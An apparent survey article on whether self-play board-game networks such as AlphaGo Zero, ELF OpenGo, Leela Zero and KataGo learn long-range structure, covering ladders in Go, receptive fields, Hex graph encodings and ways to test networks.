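# Do game-playing networks trained by self-play learn long-range structure? Evidence from Go, Hex, Othello and solved games

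## How self-play networks learn, and what counts as long-range structure

A self-play network is a neural network that learns a board game from games a program plays against itself, without imitating human games. The method drew wide attention in 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, and many later programs follow its outline.

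These programs used convolutional networks, a design from image recognition in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. This design suits Go because most of what happens on the board is local. But occasionally the right move in one corner depends on a single stone in the opposite corner. A game has a long-range dependency when changing only the contents of one point changes the right move, or the correct estimate of who is winning, in a distant part of the board.

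A program can get such a position right because its network has learned to represent the distant stone's effect, because it finds the answer during play by searching through possible moves, or because its designers built the answer into the input or the architecture. Its moves alone don't show which of these is the reason.

### The rules of Go, Hex and Othello

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. The American Go Association counts stones of one colour as connected when they are adjacent along the lines of the board, not diagonally. Connected stones form a string (also called a block or group), and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy string, the whole string comes off the board. Two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computer programs mostly use, each side counts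 its stones plus the empty points that border only its own colour, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

The ko rule forbids recreating an earlier position; without it, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. After Black captures in a ko, White must play elsewhere before recapturing, ideally making a threat that Black must answer. So the winner of a ko in the lower left can depend on who has more threats in the upper right. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, names ko as an explicit nonlocal tactic. Ladders (forced zigzag chases whose result depends on stones far from the start) and cyclic groups (strings that close into a ring around other stones) also make one part of a Go board depend on another.

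Hex has simpler rules. Red and Blue take turns placing stones on an n×n board of hexagons, usually 11×11 or 13×13, and each tries to join their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain. Stones stay where they are placed. In *From Images to Connections*, Keller, Blüml and colleagues (2023) show a position in which a certain move wins immediately if the stone on a distant cell is red, but is wasted if that stone is blue.

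Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs with a dark and a light side. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that a straight row of enemy discs has the player's own colour at both ends, which is called outflanking, and then flipping the row. Suppose White holds the six squares b1 to g1 and Black plays a1. If h1 holds a black disc, all six white discs turn black. If h1 is empty, none of them does, and the move is legal only if it outflanks discs in another direction. The player with more discs at the end wins.

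In Othello, then, the flipping rule can directly link squares that are far apart. The rules of Go (except ko) and Hex concern only adjacent points, so distant points are linked only through chains of neighbours, which can run the length of the board.

### The AlphaZero training loop

The network takes a position s and returns a policy p and a value v, written (p, v) = f(s). The policy assigns a probability to every move. The value, a number between −1 and 1, estimates the result for the player to move. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are arbitrary at first.

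To choose a move, the program runs a tree search. Each move a in the tree carries a visit count N, an average value Q and the prior probability P that the network gave it. A visit begins at the current position and walks down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits so far, and c sets its size. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy output gives the priors for the moves from that position. The search uses the value output to update the average of every move along the path, and adds one to each move's visit count. In training, AlphaGo Zero repeated this process 1,600 times per move and AlphaZero 800 times. The search then returns its own move probabilities π, which are proportional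 to the visit counts raised to a power that controls how much the program explores.

The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. AlphaGo Zero sampled its first 30 moves from π for variety and afterwards took the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the top of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search would sometimes try moves the network had dismissed. The rules give the final result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program stores each position of the game together with its π and z. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

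(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result. The middle term is a cross-entropy, summed over all moves, that pulls the policy towards the search's choice. If the search puts 0.9 on a move to which the policy gave 0.01, that move alone adds about 4.1 to the loss, compared with 0.1 if the policy gave it 0.9. The last term keeps the weights small (its c is a separate constant). The updated network then guides the next batch of games. Search usually picks better moves than the policy does alone, so the network usually has better moves than its own to imitate. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only after winning more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated the network continually.

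A network can learn the effect of a distant stone from either training target, the game result z or the search target π. The result z covers a whole game of perhaps two hundred moves, and as Wu points out, a single win or loss doesn't show which region of the board the network misjudged. The search target is more specific because it can change when a single distant stone changes. Search accounts for distance by playing out the sequence until the fight reaches the distant stone, where a purely local evaluation is good enough.

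The network's priors influence which moves the search tries. In AlphaGo Zero, an untried move starts at Q = 0 and gets an exploration bonus of c × prior × √(visits to the position). If c is 1 and the position has had 1,600 visits, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.001 × 40 = 0.04. If another move already averages 0.5, the search won't have tried this move, whereas with a prior of 0.2 it would have tried it within about the first twenty visits. A network that fails to account for a distant stone can therefore pass part of that error on to the search, unless the noise added during training leads the search to try the neglected move.

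The overall effect of search is easier to measure. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move. Results for AlphaGo Zero with search therefore describe a much stronger player than results for its network alone.

Deep Q-learning, the other common way to train by self-play, needs no search. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the eventual outcome of playing move a in position s, and the player prefers moves with a high Q. The training target comes from the network's own estimate slightly later in the game. In the version Keller and colleagues used for Hex, the target is r(t) − r(t+1) + γ · max Q(s(t+2), a), where the first two terms are the reward for the player's move minus the opponent's reward for the reply,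 and the last is the best estimate after the reply, discounted by γ. A buffer stores past moves for training to sample at random, and a second copy of the network, which usually changes more slowly, supplies the later estimates to keep the target stable between updates. Information about the result therefore moves back through a game a step or two at a time, whereas AlphaZero applies the result to every position at once. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go network this way on seven graphics processors for five months. In their first three attempts, the network ended up giving the same output for every input, and it began to improve only after they added an initial training phase that used final results as targets. It reached amateur 5-dan on an online server, which they put at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. That is roughly a thousand points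 below AlphaGo Zero's network without search, though ratings from a public server and from DeepMind's internal tournament are only loosely comparable.

### What "no prior game knowledge" lets in

The phrase rules out human games, strategy hints and hand-made strategic features, but the learner still starts with some knowledge of the game. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, which it used to find legal moves, simulate positions during search and score finished games. It also had the shape of the board, because its input was a 19×19 image, and the symmetries of Go, because its training included rotated and reflected copies of positions. The input consisted of 17 planes, eight with the player's stones at the last eight time steps, eight with the opponent's, and one for the colour to move. AlphaZero did not use symmetries, which chess lacks, but its chess input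 has planes for castling rights and repeated positions.

The network's architecture also encodes knowledge of the game. Convolution applies the same weights at every point, so whatever a network learns about a shape in one corner carries over to the others. It also favours neighbouring points over distant ones. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that this suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and liberties depend on adjacency, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. They are right about the rules of Go, but those rules give rise to ko and ladders, which can depend on distant parts of the board.

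KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program, is a borderline case because it started from random play and used no human games, but its input includes features computed by ordinary code. These mark the strings that have one, two or three liberties, the areas that are provably safe, and the stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder. A correct ladder move by KataGo is therefore poor evidence that self-play taught the network to read ladders. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point at the end, in addition to the winner. The ownership predictions direct the correction to the region that the network misjudged. A run needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength without the game-specific inputs and two small endgame shortcuts, and about 1.65 times as much without the ownership and score predictions.

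An input encoding can turn a dependency that spans the board into a local one before any learning begins. Keller and colleagues give their Hex network a graph in which every empty cell is a node, with two extra nodes for Red's sides of the board. When Red claims a cell, the encoding removes that cell's node and links all its neighbours directly to each other. The empty cells at the two ends of a chain of ten red stones therefore become direct neighbours. The encoding uses only the rules of Hex, so it technically satisfies "no prior game knowledge".

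### How information crosses the board

A 3×3 convolution computes each point's new values from the point itself and its eight neighbours. An output therefore depends on a 3×3 patch of the board after one layer, a 5×5 patch after two, and a square 2L + 1 points wide after L layers. This square is the output's receptive field. The centre of a Go board is 9 steps from every edge, counting a diagonal step as one, so after 9 layers its receptive field is 19 points wide and exactly covers the board. Opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so every point can influence every other only after 18 layers, when the receptive field is 37 points wide.

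AlphaGo Zero's networks had receptive fields far wider than the 19-point board. The smaller network had one convolution followed by 19 blocks of two, which made 39 layers and a receptive field 79 points wide. The larger had 79 layers and a field 159 points wide. Both ended in output stages with fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every board point. Information from distant stones can therefore reach the output, so any trouble such a network has with them must have another cause.

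Those last layers can combine information from distant points only in a limited way. The policy stage reduces the 256 numbers at each point to two, then takes weighted sums across the board. A weighted sum can add evidence from two far corners, but it cannot express that a stone in one corner matters only if a chase is heading towards it from the other. The convolutional layers have to combine those facts earlier.

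Distant points may have little influence on a convolutional network's output even when they lie inside its receptive field. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how strongly an output responds to a small change at each input point. Influence travels along paths through the layers, and points near the centre of the field have many more paths to the output. With three layers and a single row of points, the numbers of paths from the seven inputs to the output are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of equal 3×3 weights and no nonlinearity, their formula gives a standard deviation of √(2n/3) points. The part of the field that carries most of the influence therefore grows only with the square root of depth, while the whole field grows in proportion to depth.

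For AlphaGo Zero's 39 layers, that formula gives a standard deviation of 5.1 points, in a field that extends 39 points each way. A stone 18 points away along the same row would have about 0.2 per cent of the influence of a stone at the centre of the field. Increasing the depth to 79 layers raises the deviation to only 7.3. These figures describe an idealised network before training. In an image classifier with 17 residual blocks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill a 32×32 image, although the theoretical field was 74×74. They measured image networks, not Go networks, and an average can hide the influence of a stone that rarely matters but occasionally decides the game. A deep convolutional Go network would still start training with nearby points having most of the influence, and it has to see enough positions in which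 distant points matter to change that.

Designers have found several shorter routes across the board.

A graph network works by message passing. Each node holds a list of numbers, and in every round it combines its neighbours' lists (by averaging, for example) and uses the result to update its own. After k rounds, a node can depend on anything within k edges. Its reach grows with each round as it would with each layer of a convolutional network, but the edges need not follow the geometry of the board. When they come from the rules of the game, as in the Hex graph, a few rounds may cover a distance that would take a convolutional network many layers.

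Global pooling summarizes the whole board in a few numbers and makes them available at every point. In KataGo, certain layers compute the mean, the maximum, and the mean scaled by board width for each of a set of channels (a channel is one number per board point). A small fully connected layer turns these into adjustments that it adds at every point. Wu began the main run with a network of only six blocks. Its convolutions reach 14 points in each direction, short of the 18 between corners, so at that stage only pooling linked one corner to another. Without pooling, the network needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength, and the difference appeared mainly in the later part of the run. However, pooling discards location. A maximum can register that a ko threat exists somewhere on the board, but it is much harder to recover from it which fight a given distant stone affects.

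Attention lets any two points exchange information in a single layer while preserving location. Each point computes a query, a key and a value, all short lists of numbers. How closely one point's query matches another's key, after normalisation, determines how much of the other's value it receives, so the flow of information depends on the board position. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that learns by AlphaZero-style self-play, uses attention with each of the 64 squares as a separate token. The version that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines has 15 layers with 24 attention heads in each. Every head in every layer has to compare all pairs of points, which number 4,096 on a chessboard and 130,321 on a full Go board.

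Attention's longer reach may help little on a small board. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares convolution and attention on held-out positions. Convolution beat plain attention by 0.0060 nats (a unit of prediction error), and the best attention design, which adds a positional bias that depends on the board, beat convolution by 0.0090 nats. Both gaps are tiny, but chess is a weak test of the difference between them because seven convolutions already connect any two squares of the board, and pooling also carries information across it.

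### Kinds of test

The most direct test is to construct positions and check which move the network chooses. Good test sets contain pairs of positions that differ only at a distant point, so that the right move in one is a mistake in the other. A network that plays the same move regardless of that point gets only half of the positions right. To test the network itself, the experimenter has to switch off the search, or at least state the number of visits. A wrong move doesn't show whether the network lacks the information or has it but weighs it badly.

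To probe a network, the experimenter freezes it, records its activations on many positions and trains a small classifier to predict some fact from them, such as whether two distant stones belong to one chain. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain enough information to recover the fact, but the network may not use it. A powerful enough probe may also be computing the fact from the stone positions, which the activations also contain. Running the same probe on an untrained network is a sensible check.

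To find out what information the network uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, transplant some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If the preferred move changes, those activations were part of the cause, at least in that position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this method to a Leela network that other researchers had retrained to read only the current board, which makes altered copies much easier to construct than when the input includes past positions. However, a transplant can produce a mixture of activations that no real position would, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence about normal play.

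In some games, a mathematical rule or an exhaustive solver gives the true winner of any position, which is a stricter standard than a stronger program's evaluation. Experimenters can then count a network's errors over the entire game, or sort them by the distance between the relevant points. However, solvers work only on small or specially structured games, and a network could get a perfect score on a small board by memorizing positions.

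The last test is an adversary, a program trained only to beat a particular opponent by finding its errors. It is the only one of these tests that can find a weakness no one had thought to test for. A win proves that the weakness exists and that legal play can reach it. Other methods are needed to learn how often the weakness would matter against ordinary opponents and what inside the network causes it. If an adversary finds nothing, it may not have trained for long enough.

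### Kinds of distribution shift

A self-play program trains on games it plays against itself, and these cover only some of the positions the rules allow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, but at any point it drew its training positions from only the most recent 500,000. The random play of the first hours soon dropped out of that window, leaving strong games between near-copies of one program. Test positions can differ from this training data in several ways.

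Testing a network on a larger board than it trained on increases the distances involved, but many networks cannot run on a different board size. AlphaGo Zero's policy, for example, has 362 outputs, one for each point on the 19×19 board and one for passing. Fully convolutional and graph networks accept any size. Wu trained KataGo on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, so testing it on an unfamiliar size requires a board such as 25×25 rather than 13×13. A network may fail on a larger board because its layers no longer span the whole board, or because it has learned values that are correct only for the old size.

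Constructed positions use the same board but arrange the stones to isolate the network's dependence on a distant stone. They tend to look unlike anything two strong players would produce, with a bare line of stones on an otherwise empty board. If the network fails, the cause could be either the distance or the unfamiliar arrangement. A control position that looks just as odd but has the deciding stone close by helps distinguish the two.

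Positions from random play are unusual in every part of the board. They are easy to generate in large numbers, which makes them useful for checking a network against a solver, but they are a hard test for a network that has long been training on sensible games. How much random positions differ from the training games depends on the method. Liu and Wang sampled moves throughout their self-play games, and they describe the games they trained on as looking highly random.

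An opponent can also steer the game into positions that never arose when the network played copies of itself, and can do so again in the next game. Every move is legal, the network under test chooses half of them, and the position may look ordinary for most of the game. This shift from the training positions matters most to people who rely on the program, because an opponent who knows which positions to aim for can cause it without editing the board.

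## Ladders in Go: AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a string of stones on every move and the other can only extend it, so the stones zigzag across the board. Go players learn ladders in their first lessons. One stone near the opposite corner can reverse the result, so ladders became the standard example of a long-range dependency that self-play networks learn badly.

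### How a ladder works

Go players name a point by its column letter (skipping I) and its row number, counted from the lower left corner. Suppose Black has a stone on F4, White has stones on E4, E5 and F3, and the rest of the board is empty. White plays G4, which leaves the black stone with one liberty, F5. A string with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Black can save the stone only by extending to F5, which starts the chase.

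| White plays | Black extends to | Black's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| G4 | F5 | F6, G5 |
| F6 | G5 | G6, H5 |
| H5 | G6 | G7, H6 |
| G7 | H6 | H7, J6 |

Each extension gives Black two liberties, and White must immediately fill the correct one. If White answered F5 at G5 instead of F6, Black would extend to F6, gain three liberties and escape. With correct play, the black string moves one column right and one row up for every two extensions. The 26th extension, at T17, reaches the edge of the board and leaves only one liberty, T18. White plays there and captures 27 stones.

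If there is a single black stone on Q16, 12 rows above White's first move, the chase goes the same way until Black's 21st extension, at Q15, which joins the string to that stone. The string then has four liberties, and White can no longer put it in atari. White's position is also full of weaknesses, because the chase has left isolated white stones on both sides of the black string. If Black plays F7, for example, the white stones on F6 and G7 are both in atari and White can save only one.

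Go players call the stone on Q16 a ladder breaker. The same stone on Q10 would have no effect, because only stones close to the diagonal path matter. White should therefore start the ladder only if the path is clear, and Black should extend only if it is blocked, since a mistake by either player can lose the game.

Beginners need only a few examples to learn ladders because every move is forced and the pattern repeats. Once they notice the pattern, they can follow the diagonal by eye to the first stone on it without imagining each move. Facebook AI (2019) made this point when announcing its own research on ladders, and added that a self-play program has no stronger player to point out good and bad moves. Human beginners usually have a teacher who tells them where to look.

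### AlphaGo Zero's late start

Earlier Go networks did not have to learn ladders, because their designers gave them information about ladders as input. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict human moves and included an input that marked successful ladder captures. This input helped only slightly. The original AlphaGo also had an input computed by a ladder search, according to a passage from its paper quoted in the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. AlphaGo Zero had no such input.

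Silver and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero discovered for itself, including openings, life and death, ko, capturing races and the endgame. They were surprised that ladders "were only understood by AlphaGo Zero much later in training". They do not say when in training this happened and give no test results, so the remark establishes only the order in which they saw these skills appear. It also implies that AlphaGo Zero eventually understood ladders. The next study to examine the question did not find this in its own program.

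### The ELF OpenGo test

ELF OpenGo is a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go by Facebook's AI research group. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe a training run that started from random weights and produced about 20 million self-play games. The network had 20 residual blocks, like the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, and trained for 1.5 million steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was 0.01 for the first 500,000 steps, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the rest.

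To test ladders, the ELF OpenGo team chose 100 games containing ladders that an earlier prototype had played on a public server for Go programs. They took the position that decided the ladder from each game and added rotated and reflected copies to make 800 positions. They then tested successive versions of the network from the main training run on this set. Because the positions came from real games, unusual arrangements of stones are unlikely to explain any failures.

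Tian and colleagues plot the rate of "mistake moves" on this set, but they do not define a mistake beyond linking it to vulnerability to ladders. Presumably it means a move based on a wrong judgement of whether the ladder works. In their one example, the program, playing Black, started a ladder that it wrongly evaluated as favourable. They also do not separate working ladders from broken ones. A program that treated every ladder as working would do well or badly depending on how many of them did work, so the curve is more useful for comparing stages of training than for measuring absolute skill.

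The mistake rate rose and fell considerably during training. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after each cut to the learning rate, and then recovered. Mistakes persisted late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts per move generally reduced but did not eliminate them.

The decline after each cut in the learning rate is odd, since smaller steps usually help a network converge. Tian and colleagues do not explain it. Some of the fluctuation may be unrelated to ladders, because the network's overall results against fixed opponents also varied widely between versions, and the cuts did not reduce this variation. The test set is also small. If the network changes its answer in five of the 100 original positions and their copies, the rate moves by five percentage points.

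ELF OpenGo still won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who each played five games with no time limit. The program in these games was the prototype rather than the network in the ladder curve, and it used about 80,000 rollouts per move, fifty times as many as in self-play. In some games its estimate of its own chances dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage. In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, one player checked a game from the match and found that the older network favored running from a ladder that worked, while the retrained network rejected the move after a few thousand visits.

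### Is convolution to blame?

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolution gives a network the wrong inductive bias for ladders, so that it memorizes individual cases instead of learning the rule. An inductive bias is a tendency, built into a network's design, to learn some patterns more easily than others. Facebook AI wrote in its announcement that each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training. If so, a network would handle ladders of familiar lengths and fail on longer ones. Neither publication tests this prediction or compares convolution with another architecture on the ladder set.

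The best evidence against it comes from experiments that Wu published on GitHub under the username lightvector before starting KataGo. He trained convolutional networks to mark every group that an opponent could capture in a ladder, and they learned this easily. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders about ten points long, close to the limit of the network's receptive field. Near that limit, the predicted probability for a working ladder fell from more than 95 per cent to about 70. When he added a block that passed information along the diagonals, the network could judge ladders that extended well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

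So convolution can compute ladders when a network is trained to predict them. But when lightvector trained networks to predict the moves of strong human players, they did not learn long ladders, even with the diagonal block. Training them to predict ladders as well as moves improved their reading of short captures, but their reading of long ladders improved only when he gave the ladder target so much weight that move prediction got worse. He suspected that the games were the problem, because strong players start a ladder when it works and run from it when it does not, so a network can usually predict the next move from the ladder's presence alone.

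Those networks learned from human games, and lightvector thought that self-play might turn out differently. Still, his experiments distinguish whether a convolutional network can compute a ladder from whether playing games provides enough training signal for it to learn how, which the ELF OpenGo result does not. The architecture still has some influence, since *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that adding attention made ladders easier to recognise from a network's activations.

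*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* also provides evidence against memorization. It describes experiments on the network of Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero that has no ladder input, with the search switched off. A very small part of the network caused its response to ladder breakers, and one channel was overwhelmingly important. That channel detected the breaker about as early as the receptive field allows. A network that had stored many separate cases would probably not depend so heavily on one channel. However, the finding concerns a particular set of positions and does not show how often the network is right about ladders in general.

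In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained linear probes on ELF OpenGo to detect four patterns on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. The average score was 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for a network trained on human games. But these probes tested only whether a pattern was present, and a network can contain that information and still get a ladder's outcome wrong.

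### Too few bad ladders, and a search that stops early

Self-play has a version of the problem that lightvector saw in human games. Early in training, the program tries to escape ladders that work and loses large groups, which gives the network many examples. As it improves, both sides avoid bad ladders and the examples become rare. If the network then gets worse at judging ladders, bad ladders reappear in the games and it can learn from them again. The mistake rate would then fall, fluctuate and never reach zero, much like ELF OpenGo's, though the resemblance is only suggestive. A proper test would add ladder positions to the self-play games and leave the convolutional network unchanged.

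Search provides a training signal for ladders, even though it could also reduce the need to learn them by reading them out during play. When search reads a ladder correctly and the network does not, training pushes the network towards the search's answer. However, only positions that occur in the game become training examples. If search reads out a fifty-move ladder and rejects it, the network gets one example of declining a ladder and none of the fifty positions along the way.

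Facebook AI argues in its announcement that tree search is poor at long forced sequences, because the probability of choosing every correct move is low even when each one is likely. At 95 per cent per move, the probability of fifty correct moves in a row is about 8 per cent. But AlphaZero's search does not pick moves at random. If the network gives the right moves much higher probability than the others, the search can follow a ladder at roughly one move per visit. A ladder across the whole board should then take about sixty visits out of 1,600.

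In practice, search often stops before the end of the ladder. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a Go forum post, the player xela tested seven Leela Zero networks on ladders running from the lower left towards the upper right, with 2,000 visits per position. The results include the prior probability that each network gave to White's first ladder move. White should play this move when the ladder works and avoid it when a black stone breaks the ladder.

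| Leela Zero network | Residual blocks | Prior when the ladder works | Prior when it is broken | Visits to the move when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 |

The first six networks gave the move about the same prior whether or not the ladder worked. Networks 57 and 91 still avoided the broken ladder because their search read it out. Networks 116, 157 and 173 were stronger players but chose the losing move. Network 116's search gave only 34 visits to Black's escape. It followed the ladder for several moves and stopped at a position that the network rated at 79 per cent for White, although the ladder was already lost. All three stronger networks had receptive fields wide enough to include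 the ladder breaker, so limited reach did not cause the mistake.

Network 258 seems to have learned the effect of the distant stone, but the test cannot confirm it. The two positions differ in several stones, so the network may have learned something as crude as "Black is strong in the upper right". Another forum member suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to see where the network's output changed, which would be a much better test. Network 258 had also trained for longer than the others, so its size may not be the reason for its success.

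A later Leela Zero network failed in a variation of the working ladder. The forum member ez4u let White start the ladder and had Black answer with a distant stone that broke it. The network's preferred reply for White was near the new stone and did not repair the ladder. After 1.3 million visits, search had tried Black's escape only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, search found the damage within 2,000 visits.

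### KataGo's ladder features

KataGo found the problem in ez4u's position within 252 visits, using a network with only 15 blocks. It had help from four input planes about ladders that Wu gives the network. Three mark the stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder on the current turn, one turn ago and two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary code computes these planes by following the forced captures and extensions.

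In the example at the start of this section, the code marks the black stone on F4 as capturable while the path is clear and removes the mark once Black has a stone on Q16. The network does not need to connect F4 with Q16, because the input at F4 already shows whether the stone can be captured. The code runs again for every position that the search evaluates, so a distant move that breaks the ladder changes the input immediately. The network still has to learn what a capture is worth and when a larger move elsewhere should come first.

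KataGo's success with ladders therefore shows how well a network uses ladder results given to it as input, but it doesn't show whether self-play could have taught the network to work them out. Wu's experiment without game-specific inputs doesn't answer that question either. He removed the ladder planes together with all the other special features and measured playing strength, so his results don't show whether losing the ladder planes contributed to the slower learning he found. He also didn't report how well the resulting network played ladders.

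*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, which is nearly right. In the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a player reported a position in which the highest-rated KataGo network at the time misjudged a ladder and recommended a losing move, even after more than 500,000 visits. An earlier KataGo network handled the same position correctly. KataGo's input only describes ladders in the position being evaluated, so the program can still miss a ladder that arises several moves later if its search does not get that far. Lightvector's networks for predicting human moves sometimes misplayed ladders already on the board, trying to run even though the input marked their stones as lost. He attributed this to the training games, in which professionals almost never run from a ladder that works.

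## Distant cells in Hex: convolutional and graph networks compared

Hex has a simpler kind of long-range dependency than a ladder in Go. Two cells at opposite ends of the board can depend on each other because a chain of stones already connects them, whereas a distant stone matters in a ladder because of moves that nobody has played yet. To test whether networks learn this dependency, Keller and colleagues trained two convolutional networks and one graph network by self-play, then checked whether each chose the right move when only the colour of a distant stone changed.

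The graph network got almost every problem right, while the convolutional networks did little or no better than a player who ignores the distant stone. Yet one of the convolutional networks played Hex better than the graph network on most board sizes. The graph already solves part of the problem before the network receives it, which helps explain these results.

### From a board to a graph

The graph comes from the Shannon game, which two players play on a network of nodes and links. One player, Short, tries to join two special nodes, the terminals, by claiming other nodes. The other player, Cut, tries to separate the terminals by deleting nodes. Hex is a special case in which every cell is a node, neighbouring cells are linked, and the terminals are Red's two sides of the board. Red plays as Short and Blue as Cut. Blue's aim in Hex is to join the other two sides, which is equivalent to separating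 Red's sides because a full Hex board always has exactly one winner.

When Short takes a node, it disappears and its neighbours become linked to each other, as in Keller and colleagues' encoding. When Cut takes a node, it disappears along with its links. Steane (2012) points out in *Threat, support and dead edges in the Shannon game* that every mid-game position is therefore equivalent to the start of a game on a smaller graph. Red (Short) has won once the two terminals are directly linked, and Blue (Cut) has won once no path joins them.

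For example, on a 5×5 board with columns a to e and rows 1 to 5, each row sits half a cell to the right of the row above, so c3 has six neighbours: b3, d3, c2, d2, b4 and c4. Suppose Red owns the left and right sides and takes three cells in the middle row.

| Red takes | Empty cells that are now all linked to each other |
|---|---|
| b3 | a3, a4, b2, b4, c2, c3 |
| c3 | a3, a4, b2, b4, c2, c4, d2, d3 |
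| d3 | a3, a4, b2, b4, c2, c4, d2, d4, e2, e3 |

The three stones are no longer in the graph, and a3 and e3, on opposite sides of the board, are now neighbours. If Blue holds c3 instead, that node is removed without adding any links, and the shortest path from a3 to e3 has three links, for example through c2 and d2.

Suppose Red holds b3, c3 and d3, and e3 is also occupied. If the stone on e3 is red, the chain touches the right side, so every empty cell around it is linked to the right terminal. One of those cells, a3, also touches the left side, so it is linked to both terminals and Red wins at once by playing there. If the stone on e3 is blue, a3 has no link to the right terminal and playing there does not end the game. Red can instead play e2, which joins the chain to the right side. Red can then reach the left through either a3 or a4, and Blue can block only one of them.

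On a board of any size, a move wins immediately for Red exactly when its node is linked to both terminals. On a 25×25 board, the chain between the move and the distant stone might contain more than twenty stones, but none of them appear in the graph.

With this shortcut, the number of links can grow quickly. A straight chain of ten red stones in open space has 24 empty neighbours, and connecting every pair of them takes 276 links. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (Demer and Selinger, 2025) avoids this by using hyperedges, links that can join any number of nodes at once. When Red claims a cell, the hyperedges that met there merge into one, and when Blue claims a cell, it is removed from its hyperedges.

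Shrinking the graph preserves the winner but doesn't make the winner easy to find. Demer and Selinger contrast Hex with the version of the Shannon game in which players claim links instead of nodes, for which an efficient algorithm can find the winner of any position. For Hex the same problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The graph already encodes the existing chains, but the network still has to learn how to play in the empty cells between them.

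The graph also treats the two colours differently. A chain of red stones brings distant cells together, but a chain of blue stones only leaves a gap. To detect that Blue is one move from winning, a network would have to recognise that deleting one more node would separate the terminals, which can depend on the whole graph. Steane points out that in a game like Hex one can keep a second graph, with terminals for the other player, in which the two operations swap roles. Blue's chains would then be as short in the second graph as Red's are in the first.

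### Earlier Hex networks

Programs that learned Hex before this study also had help with distant connections. In *NeuroHex*, Young, Vasan and Hayward (2016) applied deep Q-learning to 13×13 Hex, using a network with ten convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They chose the fully connected layer because they suspected that a global property, whether the two sides are joined, matters more in Hex than the sum of many local ones. Besides the stones, the input marked each group already connected to one of its owner's sides. If a chain of twelve stones touched the right edge, the stone at its left end was marked as connected to that edge. Like the contracted graph, this input moves information along a chain before the network processes the board.

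Before self-play, Young and colleagues trained NeuroHex to copy a formula that treats the board as an electrical circuit, in which a player's own stones conduct perfectly, the opponent's stones block the current and empty cells resist it. The current across the board depends on all the cells together, so the network began self-play with a rough global measure of connection. The training positions came from 10,000 games by another Hex program, Wolve, and the self-play games also started from these positions. After about two weeks of self-play, NeuroHex was tested without search against MoHex, then the strongest Hex program, which had one second per move. NeuroHex won 20.4 per cent of its games as first player and 2.1 per cent as second player.

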